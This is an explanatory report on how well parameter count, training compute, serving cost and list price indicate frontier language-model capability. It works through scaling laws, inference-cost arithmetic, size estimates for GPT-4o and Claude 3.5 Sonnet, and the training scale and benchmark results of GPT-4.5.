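# Inference cost and model size as signals of frontier AI capability, and what they imply for deployment

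## What model size, training compute, serving cost and price measure

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the best general capability available at a given date. The frontier models discussed here are large language models, which read and write text in tokens (words or pieces of words). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and their rivals sell access to these models at a public price per million tokens, and anyone with an account can time the output. The developers mostly don't disclose how large their best models are, how much computing they used to train them, or how much each answer costs to produce. Buyers, investors, regulators and forecasters therefore rely on what they can observe, and they often infer that a larger or more expensive model is more capable.

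For some years, a model's size was a good indicator of its capability. Size is the number of parameters, the numbers that training sets and the model then uses to compute every token. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024), an essay for the research institute Epoch AI, reports that OpenAI's models grew from 117 million parameters in GPT-1 to 175 billion in GPT-3 two years later, and to about 1.8 trillion in GPT-4 in March 2023. The GPT-4 figure is an outside estimate that OpenAI has not confirmed. These models became more capable as they grew, but in 2024 GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet outperformed GPT-4 even though they were probably a fraction of its size.

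Inferring a model's capability from its price requires assuming that price rises with the developer's cost, that cost rises with the number of parameters, that models with more parameters also got more training, and that more training makes a model better at the work its users want done. Any of these assumptions can fail by itself. Inferring capability from size requires only the last two.

### Parameters and training compute

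A dense model uses every parameter to produce each token. A mixture-of-experts model splits part of each layer into blocks called experts and passes each token through only a few of them, so it has two sizes. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B stores 235 billion parameters (its total parameters) and uses 22 billion of them for any one token (its active parameters), so it can be called large or small depending on which count is used. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) computes the active count by dividing only the feedforward parameters, where the experts are, by the ratio of all experts to active ones. Every token still uses all the attention and output parameters.

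Active parameters largely determine how much arithmetic a token takes, and two standard approximations start from them:

- training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens
- compute per generated token ≈ 2 × active parameters

The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. Both rules come from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). Each parameter enters into one multiplication and one addition per token, which gives the factor of 2. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and takes about four more operations per parameter per token, which gives the factor of 6. Kaplan and colleagues wrote the rules for dense models; for a mixture-of-experts model, the formula uses the active parameter count. They also dropped a term that grows with the length of the text, which matters little for short texts and wide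 models but more for very long texts. The results are accurate to within perhaps ten or fifteen per cent. For Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the rule gives 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP, while DeepMind's researchers count 5.76 × 10²³.

Suppose a developer trains one model with 100 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens, and another with 50 billion on 40 trillion. Training the larger one takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The smaller one takes the same, because it has half the parameters but twice the tokens, so an outsider couldn't tell the two apart by training compute alone. But each generated token needs about 200 billion FLOP on the larger model and 100 billion on the smaller. Someone who knew only the serving cost would wrongly infer that the smaller model took much less compute to train.

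The difference matters to the developer because it applies to every token sold. Generating 60 trillion tokens with the larger model, or 120 trillion with the smaller one, takes as much arithmetic as training that model did. Erdil estimates that the cumulative cost of running language models is comparable to the cost of training them, and in some cases higher.

Training compute conventionally covers the final training run but not the experiments before it. It can also miss work that parameter and token counts don't capture. Developers now generate some of their training text with other models, and Erdil points out that this lets them use far more compute per training token without making the model bigger.

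### What it costs to produce a token

Halving the arithmetic per token does not reliably halve the serving cost, meaning what the developer spends to run the model. A GPU (the kind of chip that runs these models) has to fetch parameters from its memory before it can calculate with them, and the fetching is often the slower part. For the simplest case, a dense model on a single chip with short prompts, Erdil takes the time per token as the longer of two durations:

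- reading: parameters × bytes per parameter ÷ memory bandwidth
- arithmetic: 2 × parameters × batch size ÷ chip speed

Batch size is the number of requests the chip handles at once. The chip reads the parameters once for the whole batch but does separate arithmetic for each request. With Erdil's figures for an Nvidia H100 (10¹⁵ operations and 3.3 terabytes of memory reads per second, two bytes per parameter), the reading and the arithmetic take equal time at a batch size of about 300. A chip serving one user at a time would therefore take about 300 times as long per token as the arithmetic alone.

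The cost of serving the same model varies with traffic. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites measurements by Zhuang and colleagues, who cut the cost of serving a medical model by a factor of 2.6 by raising the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 48. A developer with millions of users can fill its batches, but a small host of the same model may not get enough requests to do so.

Batching also makes the cost of serving a mixture-of-experts model depend on its total parameters. If a model uses one expert in 32 for each token, a single request reads about 3% of the experts from memory. If requests pick experts at random, 32 simultaneous requests will use 64% of the experts on average, and 200 will use nearly all of them. At commercial volumes, the amount of arithmetic therefore depends on the active parameter count while memory traffic depends on the total, so no single "size" can be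 inferred from the cost.

The simple 2-per-parameter rule accounts for about a sixth of the estimated cost of serving Meta's Llama 3 70B, a dense model with published weights. Erdil puts the arithmetic at about $0.11 per million tokens, assuming $2 per H100-hour and fully busy chips. His full model, which includes memory reads and the delay when chips exchange results over a network, gives $0.70 for an efficient set-up at a speed users would accept.

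Numerical precision affects the cost almost as much. Storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16 lowers the cost of the same model from $0.70 to $0.37, and using 4 bits lowers it to $0.23. These figures come from a theoretical model, but its predictions are fairly close to the prices and speeds of actual hosts, even though Erdil did not tune it to fit the market.

Long prompts add a different cost, because for every new token the chip rereads the key-value cache, a stored record of all the earlier tokens. Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, stores about 360 kilobytes per token, so at a context of 100,000 tokens the chip reads 36 gigabytes of cache for each token it generates. This reading alone costs about $6 per million output tokens. DeepSeek-V3 compresses the cache to about 60 kilobytes per token, which makes it roughly six times cheaper than Mistral Large 2 at that length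 when served slowly. The saving comes from the design of the attention mechanism, not from parameter count.

Erdil compares three generations of Nvidia hardware running Llama 3 70B and finds that each new generation delivers about 25% more tokens per second to a user at the same cost per token.

Outsiders can also observe speed, which is a somewhat better clue to model size than cost is. For dense models, the attainable speed falls roughly with the square root of the parameter count. Hosts reached 400 tokens per second with an 8-billion-parameter Llama, so the rule predicts 135 for 70 billion parameters and 56 for 405 billion. The fastest hosts on Nvidia chips came close to both figures. Speculative decoding can distort size estimates based on speed. A small model drafts several tokens ahead and the large one checks them in one pass, which leaves the statistics of the output unchanged. In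 Erdil's calculation, this doubles the speed of the 405-billion-parameter model at a given cost. An outsider who applies the square-root rule without knowing about the doubling will underestimate the model's size fourfold.

### From serving cost to list price and cost per task

Developers list separate prices for input and output tokens, so $5/$25 means $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. Output costs more to serve because a chip can process a whole prompt in parallel but has to write the answer one token at a time. Erdil estimates that at short contexts this should make output about three times as expensive as input, which is close to the ratio OpenAI charged for GPT-4o.

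A model's price includes a margin that the developer sets, so its level doesn't directly measure serving cost. Where many firms host the same open-weight model (one whose weights anybody can download), competition keeps the margin thin. Erdil found that hosts of the Llama 3 models charged less than twice the rental cost of the GPUs. A closed model has fewer sellers, often only one, so outsiders have to guess the margin. Erdil estimated that a very well optimised operation might have served the original GPT-4, which has 1.8 trillion parameters, at the price and speed of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and broken even. He settled on about 400 billion parameters for Sonnet, chiefly because he assumed that Anthropic was charging a significant markup. A different assumption about profit would have changed his estimate by a factor of four.

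A chip shortage can also raise a model's price. A developer short of chips has to weigh serving the model against other uses for them, such as training the next model or serving one that earns more per hour. It may then set a high price to limit demand to what its chips can serve, and that price will fall when more chips arrive, even if the model stays the same.

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service*, compared the list prices of open-weight models, whose sizes are known, across the hosts on a Chinese routing service in late 2025. Neither total nor active parameter count determined the price, and models with similar active counts sold at different prices. Most hosts of popular models charged within 5% of the original developer's price, though their speeds varied widely. The hosts appear to have copied a reference price regardless of their own costs.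 Sending about 1.5 million requests for one Qwen model to cheaper hosts would have cost 37.8% less than the official price. However, the study did not establish that the cheaper hosts returned answers of equal quality, and several of its authors work for the company that runs the routing service, which profits from such findings. The finding that size does not determine price does not depend on the savings figure.

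A user's cost per task is the list price per token multiplied by the number of tokens used, and models differ greatly in how many they use. A model priced at $10 per million output tokens that writes 40,000 tokens on a problem costs $0.40 per attempt, and one priced at $25 that writes 8,000 costs $0.20. Differences in token use became much more important with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which used more compute on each answer by writing long chains of reasoning first.

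Because attempts can fail, *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) proposes measuring the expected cost of one correct solution. If attempts are independent, this is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. If the model above with the lower price per token succeeds half the time and the other succeeds 80% of the time, a correct answer costs $0.80 from the first and $0.25 from the second. Among the real models tested, the most economical class depended on the task. Lightweight models were the most economical for basic quantitative problems, large models for knowledge-heavy tasks, and reasoning models for complex quantitative problems, despite their higher price per token.

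### What the scaling laws predict

The belief that more compute makes models more capable rests largely on scaling laws, formulas fitted to the results of many training runs. They predict the training objective, cross-entropy loss, which is roughly a measure of how poorly the model predicts the next token of a text, on average. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss fell along a smooth power law. With enough data, loss is proportional to the parameter count raised to the power −0.076, so doubling the parameters lowers it by about 5%. Ten times the compute, optimally allocated, lowers it by about 11%.

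They also drew advice from the fit. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model 5.5 times larger and give it only 1.8 times as many tokens. Much of the rush to very large models after 2020 followed from this, and it was probably a mistake. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, about 3.2 times each for ten times the compute. They traced much of the disagreement to a technical choice. Kaplan's team had used one learning-rate schedule for every run, whatever its length, and this made shorter runs look worse than they needed to be and data look less valuable. Their own fit has the form

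L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is parameters and D is training tokens. E is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove, the second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for too little data. Adding parameters shrinks only the second term, so a large model short of data runs into the third.

Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the prediction by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens, with the same compute budget as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tests. It also beat the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG, and it was much cheaper to run than either. Ranking the three models by size or serving cost in early 2022 would have put the best one last.

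Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, though people often quote it as the right size for any model. *Chinchilla Scaling*, a 2024 replication attempt, mentions later work in which better data lowered the optimal ratio. The ratio also ignores the cost of serving the model. At the 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of the earlier example, it would mean about 316 billion parameters and 6.3 trillion tokens, and the model would need more than six times as much arithmetic per generated token as the 50-billion-parameter one. A developer expecting heavy traffic therefore has good reason to accept a slightly higher loss and train a smaller model for longer, or distil a larger model into it, as OpenAI and Anthropic probably did with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

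Lower loss tends to go with better performance, but a 5% fall in average surprise doesn't show whether a model can now repair a program or read a contract. The scaling laws also leave out the fine-tuning that follows the main training run. Scores from Epoch AI, on an index explained below, rise with model size in some comparisons but not in others. Meta released four LLaMA models on the same day in February 2023, and their scores follow the order of their sizes: 96.0 for 7 billion parameters, 99.9 for 13 billion, 106.9 for 33 billion and 109.7 for 65 billion. That September, two different developers released Falcon-180B and Mistral 7B within three weeks of each other. Falcon scored 111.7 and Mistral 111.8. Each score is uncertain by about five points or more either way, but a 25-fold difference in parameters should still have produced a visible gap.

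### When a gain counts as a capability jump

Nearly every new frontier model is better than the last, so an expensive new model beating its predecessor is no evidence that price signals capability. The relevant test is whether size or cost signalled a capability jump, meaning a gain clearly larger than the existing trend predicts on a stated measure. Even large gains can fall short of this. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task (in human working time) AI systems can complete, found a 36-fold improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and a 25-fold improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Epoch AI notes that both fit the longer-term trend.

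The rest of this report mostly uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to measure capability. Single benchmarks are poor for tracking trends because, as Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* explains, they tend to saturate within one to three years, when the best models approach full marks and the test no longer separates them. The ECI combines nearly 40 benchmarks into one score per model, using models that took several of them to estimate how hard each one is. Epoch sets the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

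On this scale Epoch AI finds that the best available score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts the change in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. Either way a new leader has to beat a rate of more than a point a month before anybody should call it a jump. Here is that test applied to the leaders from December 2025 to June 2026, with the trend set at 14 points a year:

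| Model | Release | ECI (90% interval) | Gain on previous leader | Gain the trend predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 (153.0–157.2) | – | – |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 (153.7–159.7) | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 (156.1–161.2) | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 (159.0–164.9) | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) | 0.8 | 1.8 |

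GPT-5.5 Pro gained well over the predicted amount, but its interval overlaps with its predecessor's, and the next leader gained less than half of what the trend predicted. Over the six months, the total gain was 7.4 points against a predicted 6.9. By contrast, o1-mini was a jump. In September 2024 it scored 6.6 points above the Claude 3.5 Sonnet of twelve weeks earlier, when the older rate of 8 points a year predicted a gain of less than 2. Even the bottom of o1-mini's interval lies 3 points above Sonnet.

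The index has weaknesses that matter for comparisons this fine. *General capability*, a forum essay, compares it to IQ because modelling assumptions set the size of a point, so ten points at the bottom of the scale and ten at the top need not be equal steps in ability. Epoch says scores before 2023 are very uncertain. It also refits the whole index as it adds models and tests, which changes old scores. Llama 3 70B scored 119.1 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and 122.6 in the later table, a difference equal to about three months of frontier progress, though the model's weights had not changed. A gain of two or three points on the trend is therefore within the noise, and comparisons only make sense between scores from the same edition.

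## GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which beat GPT-4 at a smaller size

From GPT-1 to GPT-4, OpenAI's models grew about 15,000-fold, to a reported 1.8 trillion parameters, and each larger model was also more capable. Erdil calculates that if growth had continued at the pace between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the best models of December 2024 would have had close to 10 trillion parameters. The largest frontier model whose size he could find or infer had about 400 billion.

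Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had hinted at the change in April 2023, a month after GPT-4 came out. According to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*, he compared the race for parameters to the old race for higher processor clock speeds, which turned out to be a dead end. GPT-4 was the first model whose parameter count OpenAI kept secret, so outsiders had to start estimating model size at about the time size stopped tracking capability.

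### Estimating size from price and speed

In late 2024 OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4, $30 for its successor GPT-4 Turbo and $10 for the November version of GPT-4o. Turbo ran at about 55 tokens per second at most, while GPT-4o ran at 100 to 150. Because GPT-4o was both cheaper and faster, OpenAI can't simply have traded price for speed by running smaller batches, which cost more per token. A thinner margin could explain the lower price but not the higher speed. Newer chips could explain only a little of the gain in speed, and GPT-4o most likely took much less work to run.

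Erdil estimated GPT-4o's size using an internal Epoch model of serving costs. He assumed that an hour on an H200, Nvidia's successor to the H100, was worth $3 to OpenAI. He then calculated the lowest cost per token at each speed for several hypothetical scaled-down versions of GPT-4, which gave a curve for each size, with cost rising as speed increased. He used GPT-4o's speed and its price, minus an assumed margin, to find the nearest curve and thus the model's likely size. He estimated that GPT-4o was about an eighth the size of GPT-4, or roughly 200 billion parameters, but warned that this could easily be off by a factor of two.

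At GPT-4o's price of $10 per million output tokens, a chip that costs $3 an hour has to produce 300,000 output tokens an hour, or 83 per second across all its users, to cover its cost from output-token revenue. At GPT-4's price of $60, it has to produce 14 per second. If OpenAI's margins were similar on both models, each chip was producing six times as many tokens with GPT-4o.

Hardware also limits how fast anyone can serve a model of GPT-4's size. Splitting a model across more chips shortens the time each chip spends reading parameters, but the chips then wait longer for one another's results, so past a certain number, adding chips makes the model slower. In a simplified calculation from 2025, Erdil estimates a maximum of 56 tokens per second for GPT-4's reported design, using 173 H100s. Speculative decoding might double that to 112, which is within GPT-4o's range, but OpenAI would then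 have been running the hardware at its limit while charging a sixth of the old price.

The rule that a dense model's time per token grows with the square root of its size offers a rough check on Erdil's estimate of 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o. The rule fits Google's PaLM models well, whose best times per token were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds for 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Applied to GPT-4o's speed, with the 8-billion-parameter Llama at 400 tokens per second as the baseline, it implies 57 to 128 billion parameters. If OpenAI had doubled the speed with speculative decoding, the range would be about 230 to 510 billion. Erdil's estimate lies between the two ranges, but a factor of two seems a rather narrow margin of error.

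### How the assumed markup changes the estimate

The estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is weaker. Anthropic charged $15 per million output tokens and served the model at around 60 tokens per second, which Erdil estimates would about break even for a model of GPT-4's size. If cost per token rises in proportion to size, as it does in the simplest serving model, Sonnet had about 1.8 trillion parameters if Anthropic sold it at cost, 900 billion if the price was twice the cost, and 400 billion if it was four and a half times the cost.

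Erdil's figure of 400 billion therefore corresponds to a gross margin of nearly 80%. Anthropic may well have earned that much, but hosts of open-weight Llama models were charging less than twice their chip costs, and a similar markup would make Sonnet more than twice as large as he guessed. His one other clue was that Sonnet hardly slowed down on prompts of 100,000 tokens. A model already near the limit of its hardware would slow down more, though an attention design with a small key-value cache would also help at any parameter count.

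GPT-4o's high speed and low price together suggest that it was much smaller than GPT-4, under most assumptions about OpenAI's profit margin. The same conclusion about Claude 3.5 Sonnet depends mainly on assuming that Anthropic charged well above its costs. Neither company has confirmed its model's size.

### The scores beside the sizes

Open-weight models give firmer evidence of the shrinkage because their sizes are known. The scores below come from one edition of Epoch AI's ECI. The sizes of the first three models are reported or estimated, and the rest are public.

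| Model | Version released | Parameters | ECI (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.8 trillion (reported) | 125.8 (121.4–133.4) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | about 400 billion (estimate) | 130.0 (127.3–137.5) |
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | about 200 billion (estimate) | 129.3 (127.0–133.3) |
| Mistral Large 2 | November 2024 | 123 billion | 128.7 (126.1–132.8) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 70 billion | 127.5 (125.2–131.9) |
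| Gemma 3 27B | March 2025 | 27 billion | 131.1 (127.9–135.7) |

All the intervals overlap with GPT-4's, so "beat" is slightly too strong for any one of these comparisons. It's safer to say that models a fraction of GPT-4's size were at least as good. The table overstates how much less computation the smaller models need, because GPT-4 was reportedly a mixture-of-experts model that used only some of its 1.8 trillion parameters for each token, while Mistral Large 2 and Llama 3.3 are dense and use all of theirs.

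Neither GPT-4o nor Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a jump in capability over GPT-4. Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4 and scored 4 points higher on the index, compared with the 10 points expected from the older trend of about 8 points a year. GPT-4 had led the index for roughly a year, longer than any model since.

Among the four closed models, higher list prices mostly went with lower scores. From most to least expensive, the models are GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo (which scored 127.6), Sonnet and GPT-4o. Their scores rise in that order, except that Sonnet beat GPT-4o by less than a point. Size still mattered within one product line at one time. GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI released in July 2024 as a smaller version of GPT-4o, scored 126.9, about 2 points below the full model's August version.

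Training compute did not fall with model size at first. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, the same for Mistral Large 2 and, speculatively, 2.7 × 10²⁵ for Sonnet. An outsider who knew these totals would have had less reason to underrate the smaller models. Compute would have been a less useful guide to Gemma 3, which Google trained two years after GPT-4 with about a ninth of the compute, and which scored 5 points higher.

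### Why developers made their models smaller

Demand changed the economics. After the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, developers had far more users than they had probably planned for, and every parameter added to the cost of each token they served. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added this cost to the scaling law from Hoffmann's team at DeepMind. They hold the training loss fixed and look for the parameter count N and number of training tokens D that minimise

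6 × N × D + 2 × N × (tokens served)

which is the training compute plus the compute for all later use, counting both input and output tokens. When the model serves few tokens, the second term hardly matters and DeepMind's advice stands. As usage grows, it becomes worth spending more on training to get N down.

Their main example is a developer who wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model trained in the DeepMind way and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens. By the same loss formula, a 7-billion-parameter model can match it if the developer trains it on a little over twice as much text:

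| | 13 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 577 billion | about 1.24 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 4.5 × 10²² | 5.2 × 10²² |
| Compute to serve 2 trillion tokens (FLOP) | 5.2 × 10²² | 2.8 × 10²² |
| Total (FLOP) | 9.7 × 10²² | 8.0 × 10²² |

The smaller model takes more compute to train but 17% less overall, and the savings from running it exceed the extra training compute after about 600 billion tokens of use. Training a model on more tokens than DeepMind's recommended ratio is called overtraining, but it is the sensible choice for a developer whose models are heavily used.

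The case for overtraining is stronger when measured in money than in arithmetic, because chips do much less useful arithmetic per second when they generate text than when they train. Sardana and colleagues find that a 70-billion-parameter model trained in the DeepMind way and serving 2 trillion tokens needs only 1.3% more arithmetic than the best alternative but costs 36% more than the cheapest one. They assume that chips reach 1% of their arithmetic capacity during generation and 50% during training. The 1% figure is pessimistic for a developer with full batches (Erdil's cost figures for Llama 3 70B imply around 16%), so a large developer would probably save less from overtraining.

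The saving also depends on the loss formula holding far outside the range where DeepMind tested it. Sardana and colleagues tested this by training 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. The models kept improving as the ratio rose, but more slowly than formulas fitted to ordinary ratios predict, so the 7-billion-parameter model in the example would need somewhat more text than the table shows. Only the smallest models were trained at the most extreme ratios, and all 47 were much smaller than GPT-4o.

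Meta's Llama series shows how far developers went in training small models on more data. Meta trained the first 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1 trillion tokens, the Llama 2 model of that size on 2 trillion, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Llama 3 therefore had nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, compared with DeepMind's ratio of about 20. Training compute rose about 17-fold over the series, while the parameter count barely changed.

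Erdil notes that developers also used distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, to get more capability out of small models. In the simplest version, the large model generates a high-quality dataset and the developer trains the small one on it. A developer with access to the large model's internals can also train the small model to match the probabilities the large one assigns to each possible next token. In January 2025, DeepSeek openly trained existing 14-billion and 70-billion-parameter models on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. Erdil infers from the size and quality of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet that they were probably distilled too.

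If he is right, the public signals left out an important part of what it took to make these models. The price and speed of a distilled model reflect only what it costs to run, not the larger model it was distilled from, which the developer may never have sold. A model with a low price may therefore have been very expensive to train.

Reasoning gave developers another reason to make models smaller. They used to think a model was fast enough if it kept up with a human reader, at around 10 tokens per second. If a model writes ten hidden reasoning tokens for each one the user sees, it needs to produce more than 100 per second to keep up. Erdil thought this had pushed OpenAI in particular towards smaller models. He didn't expect models to keep shrinking, partly because developers could switch to DeepMind's scaling law only once, and he predicted that the next generation would be at least as large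 as GPT-4.

### The same method on the models of 2026

Analysts still try to estimate the size of closed models. The Memo's *Special edition* (2026), a newsletter issue on Claude Opus 4.6, estimates the model's size from its price, the sizes and prices of similar mixture-of-experts models, and guesses about Anthropic's chip supply and number of users. It does not list speed as an input, and there are good reasons to give speed less weight now than Erdil could in 2024.

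A developer can choose to serve a small model slowly in large batches to save money, but it can't serve a huge model faster than the hardware permits. High speed therefore puts an upper limit on a model's size, while low speed is only weak evidence of its size. Erdil finds that each model has a range of efficient combinations of speed and cost, so a developer can also sell the same weights in a standard mode and a faster, more expensive one. Anyone estimating the model's size from the fast mode's price has to know how much of the extra price is for speed.

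New chips can make the calculation useless. Token Pricing's *Reference*, an unsigned price table that gives no source for its speeds, lists Llama 3.1 405B at about 50 tokens per second from the host Together and about 970 from Cerebras, which builds its own very different chips. The square-root rule gives about 510 billion parameters from the first speed, fairly close to the actual 405 billion, but 1.4 billion from the second. Even if those speeds are only roughly right, the method works only when the analyst knows what hardware the developer uses.

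Less exotic hardware also affects speed and price. In the H100 systems that Erdil models, each chip exchanges data at 450 gigabytes per second with the seven others in its server, but at only 50 with chips in other servers. These slower links limit a model too large for one server. Moving it to a newer system that joins many more chips at full speed can make it both faster and cheaper with no change to its weights, the same pattern that indicated GPT-4o was a smaller model. For a mixture-of-experts model with full batches, such a system can also spread the time spent reading the experts over so many requests that the total parameter count has little effect on the price of a token.

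A model's design also affects its speed. By Erdil's formula, a model with half as many layers, each wide enough to keep the parameter count the same, runs about 1.6 times as fast, so the square-root rule would underestimate its size by a factor of 2.5. The amount of text per token also varies between models. Token Pricing reports that Claude Opus 4.7 splits text into about 35% more tokens than older Claude models, so its price per token and tokens per second can't be compared directly with theirs.

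Scarce chips can also distort the price. Epoch AI expects that if current trends continue, a shortage of computing power will push up the price of the most capable models while everyday users move to smaller ones. An analyst who assumed a constant markup would then overestimate the size of the most capable models. Some researchers instead try to infer a model's size from how many obscure facts it gets right.

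## GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, where more training compute did not win

Erdil's prediction that the next generation of models would be at least as large as GPT-4 came true within months. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. Its announcement, *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), describes the model as the company's largest and its best yet for chat. OpenAI declined to disclose the model's size or training compute, according to Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025).

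GPT-4.5 came close to being a test of pretraining alone. OpenAI had scaled up pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, well beyond GPT-4's. Unlike o1 two months earlier, GPT-4.5 was not trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI claimed that it knew more, followed instructions better, made up fewer facts and felt more natural to talk to. Quartz quotes Sam Altman calling the model "giant" and "expensive", and he warned that it wouldn't crush benchmarks.

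### The price and the chip shortage

OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, which were 30 and 15 times GPT-4o's prices. The output price was also two and a half times the $60 that OpenAI had charged for the original GPT-4. TechCrunch gave the GPT-4.5 prices in a report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Sam Altman Says the Company Is 'Out of GPUs'*, and Lockwood's notes on the model, which cite OpenAI's documentation, list the same ones. At $150 per million output tokens, a chip that costs $3 an hour covers its cost by producing fewer than 6 output tokens per second across all its users, compared with 83 at GPT-4o's price.

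A very large model would explain such a price, but OpenAI also had a reason to discourage use. Altman said the company had wanted to release GPT-4.5 to its $20-a-month and $200-a-month subscribers together but was "out of GPUs", so only the $200 subscribers and developers got it at launch. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has run out of GPUs, says Sam Altman* (2025) reports that he promised to add tens of thousands of GPUs the following week. All the $20 subscribers had access by 5 March. Outsiders couldn't tell how much of the price covered the cost of running the model and how much was meant to limit demand to what the GPUs could serve.

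OpenAI labelled GPT-4.5 a research preview and warned developers on the first day that it might not keep serving the model through its API (the interface other companies' software uses to access the model). It had not yet decided, because it had to balance serving GPT-4.5 against building future models.

### The size of the training run

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low ends gives a cost of about $130 million and the high ends $1.2 billion, but the true values are unlikely to be all low or all high. Using the geometric mean of each range's endpoints gives 185 million chip-hours and about $390 million. That fits a remark in Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-4.5 probably cost slightly less to train than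 xAI's Grok 4, which cost about $500 million.

Epoch worked from chips and days because it had better evidence for those than for the number of operations. We can roughly convert them to operations using the earlier figure of 10¹⁵ operations per second for an H100 and the assumption by Sardana and colleagues that chips reach half their capacity in training. The middle estimate is then 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 16 times Epoch's figure for GPT-4, and the low and high estimates are 7 and 34 times that figure.

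OpenAI aimed to train GPT-4.5 with ten times the compute of GPT-4. In a company discussion that Lockwood excerpts, a team member explains that each whole number in the GPT series stood for a hundredfold increase, so half a number stood for a tenfold one. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said that no single cluster had enough compute, so the team had to train across several. The chips were therefore probably idle more of the time than the conversion assumes, and the real multiple may be nearer ten than sixteen. Using several clusters also makes the chip count less certain, since Epoch based it partly on satellite images of one Microsoft site in Arizona.

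The fit from Kaplan and colleagues implies that ten times the compute should lower the training loss by about 11%. OpenAI's team said in the same discussion that the loss had again fallen predictably, and that the improved model showed more knowledge, common sense and feel for nuance. They also said that with GPT-4.5 they had become "much more data bound" in some areas. The formula from Hoffmann's team at DeepMind implies that a developer short of good text gains less from ten times the compute than one who can expand the model and the data together.

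### Better than GPT-4o, worse than o1

OpenAI published scores for GPT-4.5 beside its other models at launch and again in April 2025, in *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*. The table combines these scores with those from one edition of the ECI. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions chosen to be difficult, AIME is an American mathematics competition, GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science, and SWE-bench Verified tests the ability to repair real software. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the cheaper GPT-4.1 answer without a reasoning stage, while o1 and o3-mini reason first.

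| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4.1 | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 38.2% | 62.5% | – | 47% | 15% |
| AIME 2024 | 13.1% | 36.7% | 48.1% | 74.3% | 87.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 46.0% | 69.5% | 66.3% | 75.7% | 77.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 33.2% | 38.0% | 54.6% | 41.0% | 49.3% |
| ECI | 129.4 | 137.6 | 137.5 | 142.7 | 141.5 |

GPT-4.5 was clearly better than GPT-4o, although part of the gap on GPQA comes from how GPT-4o's answers were extracted. OpenAI notes that GPT-4o scores about 54% when another model extracts them. GPT-4.5 did worse than o1 on everything in the table except SimpleQA. It beat o1 in some other comparisons, earning $186,000 to o1's $160,000 on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance software jobs with real prices attached, and following difficult instructions slightly better.

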